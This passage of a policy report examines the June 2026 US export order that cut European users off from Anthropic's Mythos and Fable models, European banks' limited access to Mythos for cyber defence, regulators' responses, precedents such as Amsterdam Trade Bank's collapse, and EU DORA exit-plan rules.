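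Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The department dropped the licence requirement a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Legal doubts about such an order do little to protect a European bank's access, because a company that defies an export order risks prosecution. Anthropic complied within hours even though it disagreed. A court might rule a year later that a cut-off was unlawful, but the bank would have to manage without the model until then.

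### Why Americans lost the models too

The licence requirement did not apply to American citizens or lawful residents. Anthropic could have kept serving them if it could identify them, but it said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Knowing a customer's location would not have been enough. A German programmer at a bank in New York was a foreign person under the order, and serving an American colleague in Frankfurt would also have been a problem because the order covered supply to any destination abroad.

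The order applied to Europeans but not to Americans, who lost the models because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. This difference had little practical effect in June, but it could matter another time. A shutdown that hits American companies gives them a reason to press their government for a quick settlement. If developers learn to verify users' nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and the US government would face less pressure to lift it.

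### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

The order to Anthropic came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to promise lighter regulation. The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would let the government examine certain models before release. Classified tests would determine which models the framework covered. A developer could give officials up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with trusted partners, and public release would usually come later, so the full wait could exceed 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier version of the executive order had allowed 90 days. The final version expressly ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

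On 26 June, before officials had finished the framework, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but narrowed it at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

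CNBC reported that month that the administration was starting to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases.

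### The dispute over licensing

In August, Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government had created a licensing system without calling it one. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let officials determine what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress has not explicitly given them that authority. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they have reason to treat a request as an instruction.

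A think tank on the right shares this complaint with the administration's opponents. On the day OpenAI limited its release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a de facto preapproval regime. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the government had still not published the finished framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

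The administration's case for the order begins with the danger of a very capable model that was available to anyone and whose safeguards seemed to have a flaw. Officials acted within days of its release. Mayer Brown doubted the order's legal grounds but thought public evidence of the models' offensive abilities gave some basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence would use them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick presented the outcome as cooperation, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

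Some critics accept part of this. Conner wrote that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it does so through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the government decides and who can challenge its decisions.

"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened in June and July. Two leading American developers waited for officials' agreement before making their best models generally available, and Lutnick himself used the word "approve" for that agreement. But the system lacks what normally comes with a licence, such as published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, though it would have risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's.

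European banks might be better off under an open licensing system. They could look up which models it covered and how long decisions took, and their supervisors could ask them to plan for a delay or refusal. They can't plan this way around a confidential framework, especially when they don't know whether it treats foreign customers differently.

### Effects on European firms

The clearest reported harm outside the United States was to cyber defence. Axios reported that losing the two models had held back the cyber capabilities of America's allies. AFP's account of Lagarde's speech, carried by Lecourrier.vn, describes an abrupt interruption for European users but does not name any bank that had to stop a service.

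The order probably did little damage to banks' daily business. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, probably including bank employees, but it had been public for less than a week, and a large bank could hardly have finished testing it for important work. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a bank that used an older Claude model to read contracts could have carried on as normal on Monday morning.

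The June order was therefore a weak test of the danger Lagarde described. The same letter would have caused much more trouble a year after release, if banks had come to depend on the model by then. It would also have been far worse if it had covered every Claude model, because banks could not have switched to an older one.

### What the order reveals about intent towards Europe

Nothing in the order's public record suggests that Washington was targeting Europe. The licence requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, and its legal justification concerned rivals such as China and Russia. The reported reason was a security flaw, and the department lifted the restrictions after working with Anthropic on safeguards. Published accounts of the settlement mention no demand on any European government.

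Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk in February. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were motivated more by a desire to punish the company for insisting on limits to military use of its AI than by fear of the model. This is conjecture, and the Amazon report is another plausible reason for the order. If the conjecture is right, European users lost access because of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic that did not involve them.

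Lagarde's argument does not depend on the US being hostile to Europe. The June order showed that the US government can stop a hosted model in Europe within hours by sending a private letter to one company, and that allies are not automatically exempt. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. There is still no proof that Washington would withhold a model to win a concession from Europe, which would be a different kind of decision. Such an order would probably also last longer, because fixing a security flaw would not be enough to end it.

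Even a narrower order might have cut Europe off. If Lutnick had barred only Chinese and Russian nationals, wherever they lived, Anthropic would still have had no reliable way to identify them among its users in Paris or Frankfurt, so it might have had to shut the models down there.

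## European banks and restricted access to the Mythos model

European banks had trouble getting Mythos well before the June order, and the trouble continued after the order ended. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave large American banks an early version while European banks, supervisors and governments were still asking for one. A bank that never had the model risks someone else finding its weaknesses first, though it faces no outage or backlog of unread documents.

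### Why Anthropic limited the model

Mythos can help a bank's engineers repair its software, but it can also help criminals break into the bank. Anthropic could not easily remove one use and keep the other, so it restricted access to the model. Reuters reported in April 2026 that this was why the company would not make the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available.

Security teams had automated tools for finding flaws long before Mythos. Mythos is new in that it finds weaknesses automatically and then combines them, according to Spain's central bank, Banco de España (2026). This leaves much less time between discovery and possible misuse. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, considers cyberattacks unusually well suited to AI because they proceed in defined steps and a model gets immediate feedback on whether each step has worked.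 Feedback is rarely as clear for tasks such as writing a strategy paper.

Anthropic supplied Mythos through Project Glasswing, an example of vetted access, in which only organisations approved by a developer or government can use a model. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Selected technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments use these programmes to look for and repair weaknesses in critical software, according to the ESRB's note *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026).

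Vetted access gives defenders a head start until someone outside the programme has an equally capable model, which the ESRB expects to happen soon. The developers had trained their models to write good code, and the models also became good at finding weaknesses as a result. Another company may produce the same skill unintentionally if its model is good enough at programming, and a company that trains for it deliberately may get further.

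### Who got access, and when

On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that several large US banks already had the model. Cyprus Mail's version of the story, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), said that British banks were also on the list for the next round and that Anthropic had checks to make first.

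European banks still had no access to Mythos on 19 May 2026, when Payment Expert published *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*. Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wanted the European Commission and national governments to seek access from Anthropic or the Trump administration. He warned that European banks would otherwise be defenceless against a new level of attack, according to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Lagarde complained in May that Europe was at a disadvantage in testing. Access had meanwhile extended beyond the United States to Japan, Startmag reported in *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic*.

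European officials received information about Mythos before they received the model. Anthropic agreed to brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. In the week of 25 May, the ECB called in the banks it supervises to discuss the new cyber risks, while the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). The European Parliament had arranged a hearing for 6 May with officials from the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Briefings can help supervisors judge how serious the threat is, but they don't show a bank which of its programs contain flaws.

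Some European organisations gained access before the order. According to the ESRB, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI at first offered its restricted model to anyone in the EU, but the programmes later admitted institutions from some member states. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026), and suspended it three days later.

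A week after the order, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security companies Cisco and Dragos, had kept the older Preview version while ENISA lost its access. Organisations that Anthropic had admitted early therefore had a fallback that Europe, which came late, mostly lacked.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Thomas Regnier, the EU spokesman who announced this, mentioned only ENISA, not banks.

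Britain's experience suggests that a public agency's access to AI models does little by itself to help banks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published tests of the latest models' cyber skills in May, but British banks still could not use Mythos in mid-July, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

| Who | Spring 2026 | After the June order |
|---|---|---|
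| Large US banks | Several were using the Preview version by April | About 100 US organisations, not all of them banks, regained Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Euro-area banks | Most were still waiting in late May; institutions in some EU countries joined one of the programmes before the order | Lagarde said on 1 October that only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the model |
| ENISA | The EU was negotiating with Anthropic in May | Lost access in June and was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
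| British banks | Anthropic planned to admit them in April | Still had no access in mid-July |

It is unclear which euro-area banks, if any, have been using Mythos 5 since October. A bank may have good reason not to disclose that it is searching its systems for security flaws, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

### Unequal access as a financial risk

The ESRB first argues that attackers could catch up quickly. The simulated attack that Lagarde cited in October is "The Last Ones", from the UK AI Security Institute. The ESRB estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, or about 11 steps, and the latest models can complete all 32 on the same budget. So anyone who has such a model and can pay for the computing can now complete a task that would otherwise require a skilled person.

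Banks could also have less time to install repairs. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker first and often allow up to 90 days for a repair before they publish. Attackers have then needed more time to develop a way to exploit the flaw across many organisations, but the ESRB fears that this delay could shrink to hours. Suppose a bank needs ten days after publication to test and install a repair. If mass attacks begin three weeks after publication, the bank finishes with 11 days to spare. If they begin after six hours, its systems are vulnerable for nearly ten days.

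A bank with Mythos may find a flaw before any attacker does and start fixing it sooner, while a bank without it tests its systems to a lower standard and may learn of the flaw only when the attacks begin. The harm can spread because others depend on that bank's payments, and customers who see one bank fail may doubt the rest. The ESRB adds that if investors saw the whole EU as poorly defended, EU financial firms could face higher funding costs and lose business to other countries. It also fears that a foreign government could use access for coercion.

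The argument is broadly sound, but an excluded bank's loss is easy to overstate. Much of a bank's software comes from outside companies or open-source projects. When an American bank finds a flaw in a shared product and the maker releases a fix, every European user can install it. Access matters most for software that only the bank has and for the way it has connected its systems.

Suppose a European bank has 1,000 serious undiscovered software flaws, 700 in shared products and 300 in programs its own staff wrote. If the members of Glasswing find half of the shared flaws, the bank can remove those 350 without using Mythos. With access to Mythos, it might find another 150 in its own programs.

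The bank must also repair the flaws it finds. If it can safely install 20 repairs a week, the 350 shared flaws will take more than four months, and the extra 150 will take nearly two months longer. Knowing about the extra 150 would still help, because the bank could repair the most dangerous flaws first. But a bank that repairs flaws slowly would gain less from Mythos than one that repairs them quickly. According to the ESRB, banks are slow because they must keep services running, test every change, wait for suppliers and maintain old systems that were designed with little thought to security.

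Rushing software updates also carries risks. As a warning, the ESRB cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused worldwide outages in July 2024. By some estimates, the outages cost the largest American companies more than $5 billion.

The ESRB acknowledges that data on how these models perform in the real world are limited, but finds them broadly consistent with the test results. In the mildest of its three scenarios, which are meant for discussion and are not forecasts, nobody in the EU has authorised access, and criminals use AI tools to attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. Even without access, the wider financial system keeps working, although one bank fails and several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage.

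### What the ECB and ESRB did

The board's statement on cyber risk was a formal warning, unlike Lagarde's October speech. The General Board adopted it on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board expects the new models to strengthen defences eventually but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. It also called on the EU to build up its capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy in this area, meaning that no other power could block it from acting.

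Lagarde said in Venice on 17 June that she would write to the heads of banks. The ECB's chief supervisor signed the letter, which went out on the day the ESRB published its warning. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, gave significant banks until 31 October to submit an action plan. In the short term, they were to fix flaws faster, improve monitoring and AI-enabled defences, and check that they were properly managing supplier risks. Over a longer period, they were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from attacks. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February 2027.

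Buch described the threat as a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool. She did not tell banks to obtain Mythos, which would have been impractical because neither they nor the ECB controlled access to it. Most of what she asked for is ordinary security work that a bank can do with the tools it has. AI-enabled defence is more difficult because a bank's results will depend partly on which model it can get.

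In Venice Lagarde also said that the ECB had put 109 banks through a severe cyberattack scenario and that they had since dealt with most of the weaknesses it revealed. This was almost certainly the cyber-resilience stress test of January to July 2024, which covered 109 banks and is mentioned in Buch's letter. Stan reported it as a test of AI-powered attacks, but the 2024 scenario did not depend on AI. The banks had to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. They then explained how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test.

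The exercise is still relevant because restoring a damaged database involves much the same work whether a person or a model did the damage. But it began after the attacker had succeeded, so it did not measure how quickly a bank can find and repair its own flaws, which is where Mythos would help. It also took place about two years before the model existed.

The ECB returned to the imbalance between attackers and defenders in its November *Financial Stability Review*. Attackers may be able to use cheap autonomous tools, while banks must pay for frontier models and satisfy their own governance rules, and they decide more slowly, EconoTimes reported. The European Banking Authority's risk assessment that month recommended that banks detect and contain attacks sooner, recover better, share more information and hire testers who imitate real attackers, none of which requires Mythos. At a banking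 congress in Frankfurt on 20 November, Lagarde named AI-driven cyber threats as her biggest worry and said that "toxic states" might be financing some of the attackers.

### Restriction against wider access

European officials asked to join the list of approved Mythos users, so the disagreement is about how many users should be approved and who should choose them. Almost nobody involved wants Anthropic to release the model to the public.

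Anthropic and the US government have good reason to keep the list of organisations with access short. Each new organisation brings employees who could misuse the model or lose their passwords to someone who would. If each of the 110 or so significant banks gave accounts to 20 engineers, about 2,200 more people could use it. Hosted access reduces the danger, because Anthropic keeps the weights and can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but an intruder might need only a few hours to do damage. American authorities would also find it harder to investigate a leak in Milan than one in New York.

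Large euro-area banks already guard payment systems and customer data under close supervision, so it is hard to see why a bank in Frankfurt would protect the model less well than one in New York. Keeping the criteria secret makes the exclusion harder to defend, because a rejected bank cannot fix a security weakness it hasn't been told about.

Whether it works to limit Mythos to a short list of users depends on how long its head start lasts. If other developers needed five years to match it, a short list would work well. The approved users would find flaws in shared software, everyone would receive the repairs, and few people could misuse the model in the meantime. If rivals need only months, an excluded bank misses the only period in which access would have given it an advantage. Events in 2026 suggest months, since OpenAI had its own restricted cyber model by the time the ESRB wrote its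 note, and the board expects more such models. That strengthens the case for admitting well-run banks early, including European ones, while keeping the model from the public.

### Other models and shared testing

Fable 5, the public version, is a poor substitute for Mythos when a bank wants to check its software for weaknesses. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it arranged for an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer requests that trigger the security controls. A bank that asked Fable 5 to look for weaknesses might therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8.

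OpenAI's models are a better prospect. The ESRB puts GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same class as Mythos, and ENISA had OpenAI's newer models before it had Mythos 5. A bank that wants to test its own code would probably benefit more from a model that is nearly as good and available now than from the best model at some unknown date. Theurer's word "defenceless" is therefore too strong. But OpenAI is also an American company, so the US government could restrict both models at once.

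If an open-weight model of similar ability were released, banks would have access that no government could withdraw. But attackers would get the model on the same day, so banks would lose their head start, and those slow to make repairs might end up worse off.

Shared testing avoids some of these difficulties. Far fewer people would handle the model if one approved organisation ran it and passed the results to many banks. The ESRB suggests that existing industry schemes for pooling security work could be extended to frontier models, which would especially help smaller banks that can't afford specialists. ENISA could examine widely used European software in this way. A security company with access could test a bank's own programs under contract, if the model developer's terms allowed it.

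But a central tester would need to see each bank's private code, and its records of many banks' unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target for attackers. It would also need enough staff to serve more than a hundred large banks, which constantly change their software. Shared testing could probably cover the common products and the most important payment systems well, but leave much of each bank's own software to weaker tools. The tester would itself need approval, and if the developer or the US government withdrew it, every bank that relied on the tester would lose the service.

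## Earlier cases of foreign technology being withdrawn

The United States put Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian owner, on a sanctions list in April 2022, four years before the June 2026 order. The bank lost its American technology suppliers and went bankrupt on 22 April, sixteen days after the listing. It had enough money to repay its savers but could no longer run its systems or make most payments. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Neither case involved AI, but in both an American company had to weigh serving a customer in Europe against following its own government's rules.

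### Amsterdam Trade Bank

The bank had held a Dutch licence since 1994. It had about 23,000 active savers, three-quarters of them Dutch and nearly all the rest German. For most of its history it financed commodities and shipping, and it was moving into loans for small businesses when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Alfa Bank, Russia's largest privately owned bank, owned 78% of the bank's shares.

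The EU sanctioned several of Alfa Bank's Russian owners, but not Alfa Bank itself or its Dutch subsidiary, Amsterdam Trade Bank. The subsidiary took steps to keep the sanctioned owners from accessing its money or influencing its decisions. In *Beantwoording feitelijke vragen over het faillissement van Amsterdam Trade Bank*, the Dutch finance minister, Kaag (2022), explained to parliament that EU law therefore allowed the subsidiary's staff to keep working and European companies to keep dealing with it.

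Britain and the United States went further. Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank on 24 March, and the United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. Each country gave its companies and citizens about 30 days to end their dealings, until 24 April for Britain and 6 May for the United States. Until the American deadline, *General License No. 23* from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, allowed anything normal and necessary to wind those dealings down.

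Microsoft took the bank's IT environment offline on 14 April, eight days before the bankruptcy and with 22 days of the American wind-down period left, according to the law firm VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*. The bankruptcy trustees complained that Microsoft could have taken a month but stopped almost at once, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported. But the licence allowed suppliers to continue without requiring them to. A supplier that misjudged what counted as winding down risked a penalty, and one small Dutch customer was hardly worth that risk to Microsoft.

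Other companies left at about the same time. The table is based on GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, which cites the trustees' first report, and *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank (DNB) to the finance minister.

| Supplier or partner | What it did | What the bank lost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Closed the bank's IT environment | Email and many internal records |
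| Amazon | Gave notice that it would end cloud storage | Nothing at first, but it expected to lose stored documents |
| An unnamed IT company | Stopped connecting the bank to SEPA, the euro payment system | A main route for euro transfers |
| Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS | Blocked the bank's accounts | The use of its own money there |
| Other banks, including large Dutch ones | Refused its payments | Transfers between savers and their usual accounts |
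| Software companies, mostly American | Announced that licences would end on 6 May | Programs it needed in order to operate after that date |

Computable reports that Amazon locked the bank out, as Microsoft did. GTR, which interviewed one of the trustees, reports only the notice, and its account is probably right.

According to DNB, the bank could not quickly find an able and willing replacement for any of the departing service providers. American companies were not allowed to step in, and many of the European companies that were allowed to had American business to protect. Deutsche Bank and ING, which are European but do business in the United States, blocked the accounts even though EU law let them deal with the bank.

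The bank tried to sell itself, but the deal collapsed on the evening of 21 April, and the bank filed for bankruptcy the next day. DNB did not oppose the filing.

Kaag told parliament that the main cause was the loss of operational control, and gave IT systems as an example. But the technology companies and the payment partners left within the same few weeks, so it is unclear from this case whether losing Microsoft and the software licences alone would have made the bank fail. Even if the bank had used only Dutch software, its accounts at three other banks would still have been blocked and its savers would have been unable to move their money.

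### Whether the bank was solvent

Job van Hooff, one of the bank's trustees, called it "quite solvent and liquid" in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* (2022). The accounts are consistent with that description. When the bank failed, it had assets of about €954 million and owed savers about €708 million, which left about €246 million for other creditors and any losses on its loans. Its assets had been €1.4 billion when the war began, and they fell partly because nervous customers withdrew their savings. The bank had therefore been paying out large sums for weeks while its systems still worked.

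Better evidence came later from the Dutch deposit guarantee fund, which repays savers up to €100,000 each when a bank fails. The fund paid out €670.4 million. It has since recovered €673.1 million from the bank's assets, including interest, according to Depositogarantiefonds' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). This means that the insured savings were covered all along, but the bank had lost the means of paying them out. It does not prove that ordinary creditors were fully repaid, because the fund's claim ranks ahead of theirs.

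Sebastiaan Bennink, an Amsterdam sanctions lawyer, told GTR that no Dutch bank had previously gone bankrupt because of sanctions rather than insolvency. Bank supervisors mostly watch capital and cash, which would have given them little warning in this case.

The first savers received their money on 28 April, six days after the bankruptcy, and 95% of the guaranteed amount had been paid out within a month, according to DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). About a hundred employees lost a functioning employer.

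### What the Dutch court ordered

The trustees needed the bank's records to find out what it owned and owed, and Microsoft held many of them: mailboxes, spreadsheets, committee reports and board minutes. Amazon agreed to co-operate, and according to Computable it was to release 44 terabytes of data. Microsoft refused. The trustees had set up a foundation to hold the bank's affairs outside the sanctioned group, and Microsoft called it a blatant attempt to get round the sanctions. Microsoft wanted the trustees to ask the authorities for an exemption first, which their lawyer expected to take at least six months.

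On 3 May 2022 a judge in Amsterdam ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to open the records within 48 hours and forbade it to delete anything. The penalty for disobeying was €10 million a day, up to €100 million. The order was based on article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which requires anyone holding a bankrupt company's records to give the trustees access to them. The judge saw no significant risk that Microsoft would break sanctions by complying, and accused it of playing hide-and-seek over which of its companies the trustees should sue.

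In *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, the insolvency scholar Wessels (2023) doubts part of this reasoning. The judge gave great weight to the thousands of account holders waiting for a settlement, but the guarantee scheme protected most of them anyway. Wessels would prefer EU legislation to decide whether sanctions or creditors come first. VBK suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a court order so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities afterwards. If so, a European court order can be useful even to a supplier that is willing to help.

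The judgment offers little remedy to a bank that is still open. It came 19 days after the cut-off and covered records, not a working service. The legal right belongs to bankruptcy trustees, so a bank would have to fail before anyone could use it.

The sanctioning governments were also late to grant permission. On 5 May, OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022) allowed companies to wind down their dealings with Amsterdam Trade Bank until 12 July. A week later, OFSI, the Treasury office that handles British sanctions, followed with its own *General Licence* (2022). Bennink thought the Dutch government could have approached Washington sooner. An earlier licence might have allowed the orderly closure the bank had wanted before it filed for bankruptcy, though suppliers would still have been free to leave.

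In early April 2022, German regulators took a different approach with the European subsidiary of VTB, another Russian bank, by forbidding it to take instructions from its parent. The subsidiary said this should let suppliers and other banks keep working with it. Amsterdam Trade Bank had made similar changes itself, under pressure from DNB, but although they satisfied the EU, they did not keep the bank off the American sanctions list.

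### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave international crimes. On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor until his removal in July 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Removed*, 2026). In the order, Trump accused the court of baseless actions against the United States and Israel, and barred Americans and American companies from giving Khan financial, material or technological support. Violators could be fined or imprisoned for up to 20 years.

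In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The staff also said that banks in Britain had blocked his accounts. PBS carried the story as *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The staff's account can still be true, because it concerned only one man's mailbox. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson had already said the company was in contact with the court from February, throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". So Khan did lose access, and the court knew beforehand that he might.

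Who decided to turn off the email is still in dispute. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft director, told a British parliamentary committee that the court made the decision. Microsoft later asked for the record of his testimony to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The court declined to tell heise what had happened. The practical difference may be small, since a customer that closes an account because its supplier fears prosecution isn't choosing freely.

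Microsoft has since looked for a way to avoid a repeat. Heise online, citing the magazine WirtschaftsWoche, reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers must decide which of their employees may use it. Under that interpretation, Microsoft would not block a sanctioned employee's account. Nobody seems to have tested the argument in court, and it would not protect a customer that was itself sanctioned, as Amsterdam Trade Bank was.

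By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven people at the International Criminal Court (ICC) but not the court itself, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info. American technology companies continued to serve the court. Work in the prosecutor's office slowed in the first months while staff tried to find out what the sanctions prohibited, and the court backed up evidence in case Microsoft stopped serving it. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole institution, which Trump was reportedly considering in September 2025, would "bring things to a halt".

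In response, the court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state, but it was still using Microsoft products months later. The prosecutor's office also stores and analyses its evidence with software from other American companies, which will be harder to replace than Office.

### From one organisation to a whole region

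Lagarde's warning concerned supply to Europe in general, and sanctions on a single bank or official are poor evidence of how likely Europe as a whole is to lose access. Washington sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank because of its owner, during a war in which Europe was imposing sanctions too. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2022) pointed out that no other Dutch bank had such shareholders and that the effects elsewhere were not at all comparable. A euro-area bank with ordinary owners could reasonably have concluded from Amsterdam Trade Bank's bankruptcy that it was itself safe.

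Sanctions on a larger target also do more harm to the sanctioning country's own companies. American technology companies lost almost nothing by dropping a bank with assets of €1 billion, but cutting off Europe would lose them many of their best customers, and they would lobby hard against it. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that governments have already made a similar argument on the ICC's behalf, telling Washington that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American businesses too.

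The ICC case is somewhat closer to Lagarde's concern. European governments had not sanctioned Khan, and the Netherlands, as the court's host, was trying to protect it. The United States sanctioned him anyway, over a political disagreement with a court its allies support. This weakens the assumption that Washington would use such powers only against shared enemies, though withholding a service from US allies would be a much bigger step.

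The cases are much better evidence of what happens once an order exists. Amsterdam Trade Bank's suppliers cut it off before the law required them to, some of them weeks before. Lawyers call this overcompliance, and it makes sense for a company that faces heavy penalties for doing too little and hardly any for doing too much. An order covering a region would probably lead suppliers to cut off companies it didn't clearly cover, particularly if its wording was vague. Suppliers also have different incentives in a legal withdrawal than in a technical failure. A cloud company with a broken data centre loses money until its customers are back online, so it tries to reconnect them quickly, whereas Microsoft had reason to keep Amsterdam Trade Bank disconnected.

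A bank may get less notice than the sanctions cases suggest. The American and British measures came with a one-month grace period, while the June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect immediately.

In another respect, the Dutch case makes the danger look greater than it is. Amsterdam Trade Bank lost email, payments and the use of its accounts within weeks, and was about to lose essential software. A bank that lost only a frontier model would keep all of these. An order against American cloud services would be a closer parallel.

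The orderly ending also depended on every other Dutch bank working normally. More than 200 central bank employees handled the payout, and savers received their money in accounts at other banks. At the end of 2025 the guarantee fund held about €5.2 billion, enough for seven banks of that size, while guaranteed Dutch deposits totalled €637 billion. The fund was not designed for many banks failing at once. If a regional order stopped essential services, the banks in trouble could not count on healthy banks to take over their customers.

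In April 2022 Amsterdam Trade Bank could find no replacement supplier that was both able and willing to serve it. Some European companies turned the bank down even though the law allowed them to serve it. This matters to other banks because an exit plan usually considers whether another company has the right product and how long the move would take, but not whether that company would accept the bank as a customer.

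## What EU law requires banks to prepare for

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks in the EU to write exit plans. Since January 2025 it has governed how financial firms manage technology risk, including risk from suppliers. Meeting all its requirements would have left a bank better prepared for the cut-off of 12 June 2026. But the requirements work best when a supplier goes bankrupt, lets its service deteriorate or gets into a dispute with a customer. A bank usually has some time to react to these events, whereas the June order left it a few hours.

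The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, and the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of its laws, showed no amendments at the end of August 2026. DORA may still change. On 27 October, Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU commissioner for financial services, met financial firms and consumer groups to discuss how the law works in practice, and some participants wanted it changed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026).

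### Which uses of AI the law covers

DORA's supplier rules apply to digital services that a bank receives on an ongoing basis. This includes hosted access to a frontier model, whether the bank buys it from the developer or through a cloud company. The rules mostly do not apply to an open-weight model on the bank's own machines, because no one supplies an ongoing service that could end. The bank must still manage the model like any other system it runs.

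The strictest rules apply only when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its legal compliance. Under Article 28(4), the bank itself decides whether a service meets this test before it signs a contract. Screening payments for fraud would count, but drafting internal memos would not. A bank could therefore probably use a foreign model for much of the work that banks now give to generative AI, such as reviewing contracts, without an exit plan.

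That is sensible as long as the classification stays up to date. Suppose a team starts using the memo tool to read customers' payment instructions, and a year later nobody reads them by hand. The tool now supports a critical function, so the bank needs stricter contract terms and an exit plan, but it won't know that unless somebody notices the change.

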